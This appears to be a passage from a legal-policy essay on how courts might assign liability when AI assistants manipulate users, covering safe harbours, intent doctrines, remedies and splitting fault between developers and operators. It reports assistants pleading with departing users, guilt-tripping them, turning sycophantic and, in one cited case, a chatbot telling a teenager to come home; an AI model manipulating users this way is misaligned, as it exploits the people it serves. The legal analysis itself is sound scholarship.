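*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* favours a safe harbour for developers that follow best practices, and argues that a good-faith attempt to remove false speech should not increase a company's liability. Ayres and Balkin propose something similar for copyright. But companies may then aim only to meet the listed practices. Williams and colleagues found that public tests often missed the manipulation their models had learned, so passing one is weak evidence that an assistant is safe. A safe harbour should therefore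 cover only the behaviour a company tested for, and should end once complaints show that the company's fix has failed.

Bathaee and Hilbert would both shift the burden of proof to the company. Bathaee would often make the company justify what an opaque, autonomous system did. Hilbert would presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company proves that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An inference from missing tests is narrower than either proposal. Drawing it against a company that had no reason to test would be unfair, so courts should limit it to risks that were publicly known when the product was in use.

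### Saving intention for the penalty

Copyright law already treats liability and punishment separately. Ayres and Balkin explain that people can infringe copyright without meaning to, but that statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement is wilful. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging whether influence is ethical, likewise notes that intent can determine the severity of punishment or compensation. Some consumer laws that cover assistants work the same way. ROSCA, for example, requires proof of knowledge only for civil penalties.

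The case for letting the distinction affect penalties but not compensation is that compensation repairs an injury, which is the same whatever the company intended, while a penalty expresses blame and deters. A company that sets out to manipulate people can also choose users who are unlikely to complain. If it expects to pay for only one injury in four, damages would have to be four times the harm for it to bear the full cost. Injured users could also receive compensation before a dispute about what executives knew was resolved.

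The main objection to higher penalties for knowing about manipulation is that they give companies another reason not to look for it. The usual reply is to treat wilful blindness as knowledge, which Ashton says courts do in certain circumstances. Under the American test that Bathaee describes, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. This would cover an executive who strongly suspects that the assistant is manipulating users and cancels a study to avoid confirming it. It would not cover a company that never considered the question, so a separate penalty for failing to test would still be needed.

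### If people intend every output

Hilbert argues that "emergent" behaviour always has human intentions behind it. No model learns without an objective, and the objective comes from people. People also choose the training data, the product's audience and safeguards, what to type to the model, and whether to act once harm appears. A Character.AI chatbot told an infatuated teenager to come home. Its developers had not given it the objective of encouraging suicide, but Hilbert argues that someone designed it for intimate engagement and offered it to vulnerable users without adequate safeguards. Hilbert discloses having given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

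Hilbert cites KORA, a test of child safety in AI models, as evidence that companies control such behaviour. Scores for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models went from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then down to 77% for GPT-5.4. Hilbert calls these differences business choices. The scores show that much safer models were possible, which helps a plaintiff who must propose a better design. But the fall to 77% may have been an unwanted side effect of another change, so the scores do not show what anyone intended.

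Barthold also stresses that people choose a model's data, objectives and safeguards, but concludes that the law should protect those choices as speech. Showing that people made choices therefore does not settle whether they should be liable for the results.

One objection to Hilbert is that if people intend everything a model does, intention can't distinguish one case from another. Someone chose the reward for a nerdy style, so people would also have intended ChatGPT's goblins. Hilbert answers that the degree of each person's responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Someone who makes a one-sided die knows how it will land, while someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds and is responsible for a harmful roll only to the extent that they knew or should have known the risk.

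Grading intention by degree still separates designed manipulation from unplanned effects. An order to plead with departing users is like the one-sided die, which can land only one way, while a reward for return visits is more like a loaded die, which makes one result more likely. But at the lower levels, Hilbert's "intention" means little more than choosing something with a foreseeable risk, which lawyers already call recklessness or negligence. The theory is most useful for identifying whose decisions a court should examine.

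It is less helpful when specificity and foreseeability conflict. An instruction to "show that you enjoy the user's company" is quite specific, but its author may not have expected the assistant to plead with users. A reward for return visits doesn't specify a behaviour, yet anyone who knows the research would expect some manipulation. Hilbert gives no formula for weighing the two. Foreseeability should usually count for more, because a company can prevent a harm it can foresee, even if it stated its goal vaguely.

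### Known side effects

Ashton describes a more precise way to grade intention. A person directly intends both the result they aim at and the means they use to achieve it. In a 1960 English case, a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt an official. Oblique intent covers side effects that a person knows are virtually certain. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but knows they will.

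Suppose a company picks the version of its assistant that brings back the most users. If staff know that this version does so by pleading with users and choose it for that reason, they directly intend the pleading. If they do not care how it brings users back but are virtually certain that it will plead, they obliquely intend the pleading. If they see only a serious risk that it will plead, they are reckless.

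Staff can obliquely intend a side effect without being sure that their plan will work. Ashton quotes a 1993 definition from England's Law Commission, under which it is enough to know that the side effect would ordinarily follow if the plan succeeded. A company might think a new training reward has only an even chance of increasing return visits, but know that if it does, the assistant will ordinarily guilt-trip users too. Under this definition, the company could still obliquely intend the guilt trips.

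Oblique intent is harder to apply when a product has millions of users. If an assistant encourages something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, the company should expect about 100 such replies in ten million conversations. Once the company has measured that rate, it knows that some users are virtually certain to get such a reply. Read literally, the definition would mean that large companies intend every rare failure they measure, but not the failures they never look for.

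Ashton reports a proposed exception under which someone whose purpose is to avoid a result does not obliquely intend it. For example, a father might throw his child from a burning house to save the child's life, knowing that the fall will cause injury. A company could make a similar argument if it was working to reduce the dangerous replies, but not if it left them alone to protect its usage figures.

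### Choosing a remedy

Even if a company is liable whatever it intended, a court that wants to stop the behaviour has to know what caused it.

| Finding | Suitable order | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed behaviour | Delete the instruction from prompts, guidelines and training examples | Repeat the test conversations and measure what remains |
| Metric-driven behaviour | Change the reward, or the measure used to choose between versions, and retrain if necessary | Test for related tactics as well as the original one |
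| Retained behaviour | Set a deadline for the fix and make a named executive responsible | Compare the dates of complaints with the dates of changes |
| Unforeseen behaviour | Fix the cause and add a test for the behaviour | Run the test on every later version |

Ordering the wrong fix may leave much of the problem in place. In the earlier invented example, the app pleaded at 40% of farewells, and still did so at 12% after the prompt was deleted. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, penalizing forbidden tactics in the reward worked better than listing them in the prompt. An order that names only one tactic may encourage another, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant showed.

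### Executives

Strict liability is easier to justify for a company than for a person, because a company can insure itself and spread the cost among its customers. An executive should be personally liable only if they took part in the wrong, or knew about it and could have stopped it.

Knowing how the behaviour arose helps to identify the people responsible for it. If it was instructed, someone wrote the instruction and someone may have approved it. For behaviour driven by a metric, an investigator has to find out who chose the metric, who saw its effects and who could have changed it.

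The Florida Attorney General alleges in a complaint that Sam Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. The state wants to hold Altman liable for "utter disregard for the risk to human life", according to the National Law Review. Directing safety policy does not prove that he knew of a particular fault, so evidence of which warnings reached him would matter more than his job title.

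### Dividing liability between developer and operator

One company may pretrain a model, another fine-tune it and a third offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin would base each company's duty on its role. Hilbert would divide liability according to how much each party's decisions shaped the harmful output. A developer would bear a smaller share if an operator later removed its safeguards, and a user who deliberately provoked the output could also bear a share.

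The experiments on the app that pleaded at 40% of farewells offer a starting point for dividing liability. The operator wrote the prompt, and another company did all the training. In the two cases worked out earlier, the prompt's average effect was 15.5 or 30 of the 40 percentage points, so the operator's causal share would be about 39% or 75%.

A court should then adjust these shares for fault. The operator should pay more if it ignored the developer's warning that affectionate prompts made the model plead with users to stay, and the developer should pay more if it knew of the problem and concealed it. The same behavior can be metric-driven for the developer and retained for the operator, so a court could not divide the damages from a single finding that the behavior was "designed" or "emergent".

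Where the companies' contributions cannot be separated, Hilbert would let the victim recover the whole amount from either of them, which matters if an operator goes bankrupt. For cases with many contributors, Hilbert suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, which requires each contributor to prove that its share was limited. This rule seems fair to injured users, who cannot see the contracts, prompts or training records. It could be harsh on a small developer who published a model for anyone to use and has no records of what others did with it.

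### Where the positions really part

Ayres and Balkin, Bathaee and *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* would all reject blanket strict liability for AI and hold companies to some standard of care. They differ from supporters of a pure effects rule over who should bear the loss when reasonable precautions would not have prevented the harm. The disagreement matters more if careful companies are often surprised by how their models behave. Researchers had warned of flattery for years, but Blank and colleagues found that training examples with no visible sycophancy could still make a model sycophantic. Counting the harmful behaviours that good pre-launch tests missed across many releases would show how common such surprises are.

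The free-speech dispute depends partly on how companies would respond to liability. Researchers could study this by comparing accounts registered to minors in Washington and Oregon with similar accounts elsewhere, before and after those states' laws take effect in January 2027. Barthold's and FIRE's fears would look justified if the assistants began refusing to discuss loneliness, and exaggerated if the assistants pleaded with users less but remained willing to discuss it. However, companies might change their products nationwide, which would hide the difference between states.

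The innovation argument depends on what precautions cost. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 short conversations to find frequent pleading on an app, and even a small company can afford a test of that size. Finding rare harms or retraining a large model costs far more, so a duty to test could reasonably demand more from companies with more users.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether lawsuits discourage research, because they cannot count the studies a company decided not to run. Litigation does not always stop a company from publishing, since OpenAI published its estimate of users showing signs of psychosis or mania after Adam Raine's parents had sued the company.

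Evidence cannot settle how much blame a company deserves for choosing a goal and not caring how its model would reach it. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means to one's chosen end. Her point applies to a company that knows its assistant brings users back by making them feel guilty, but not to one that expected better answers to bring them back, because its staff never chose guilt as the means. If the second company should have known better, it is more accurate to accuse it of carelessness.
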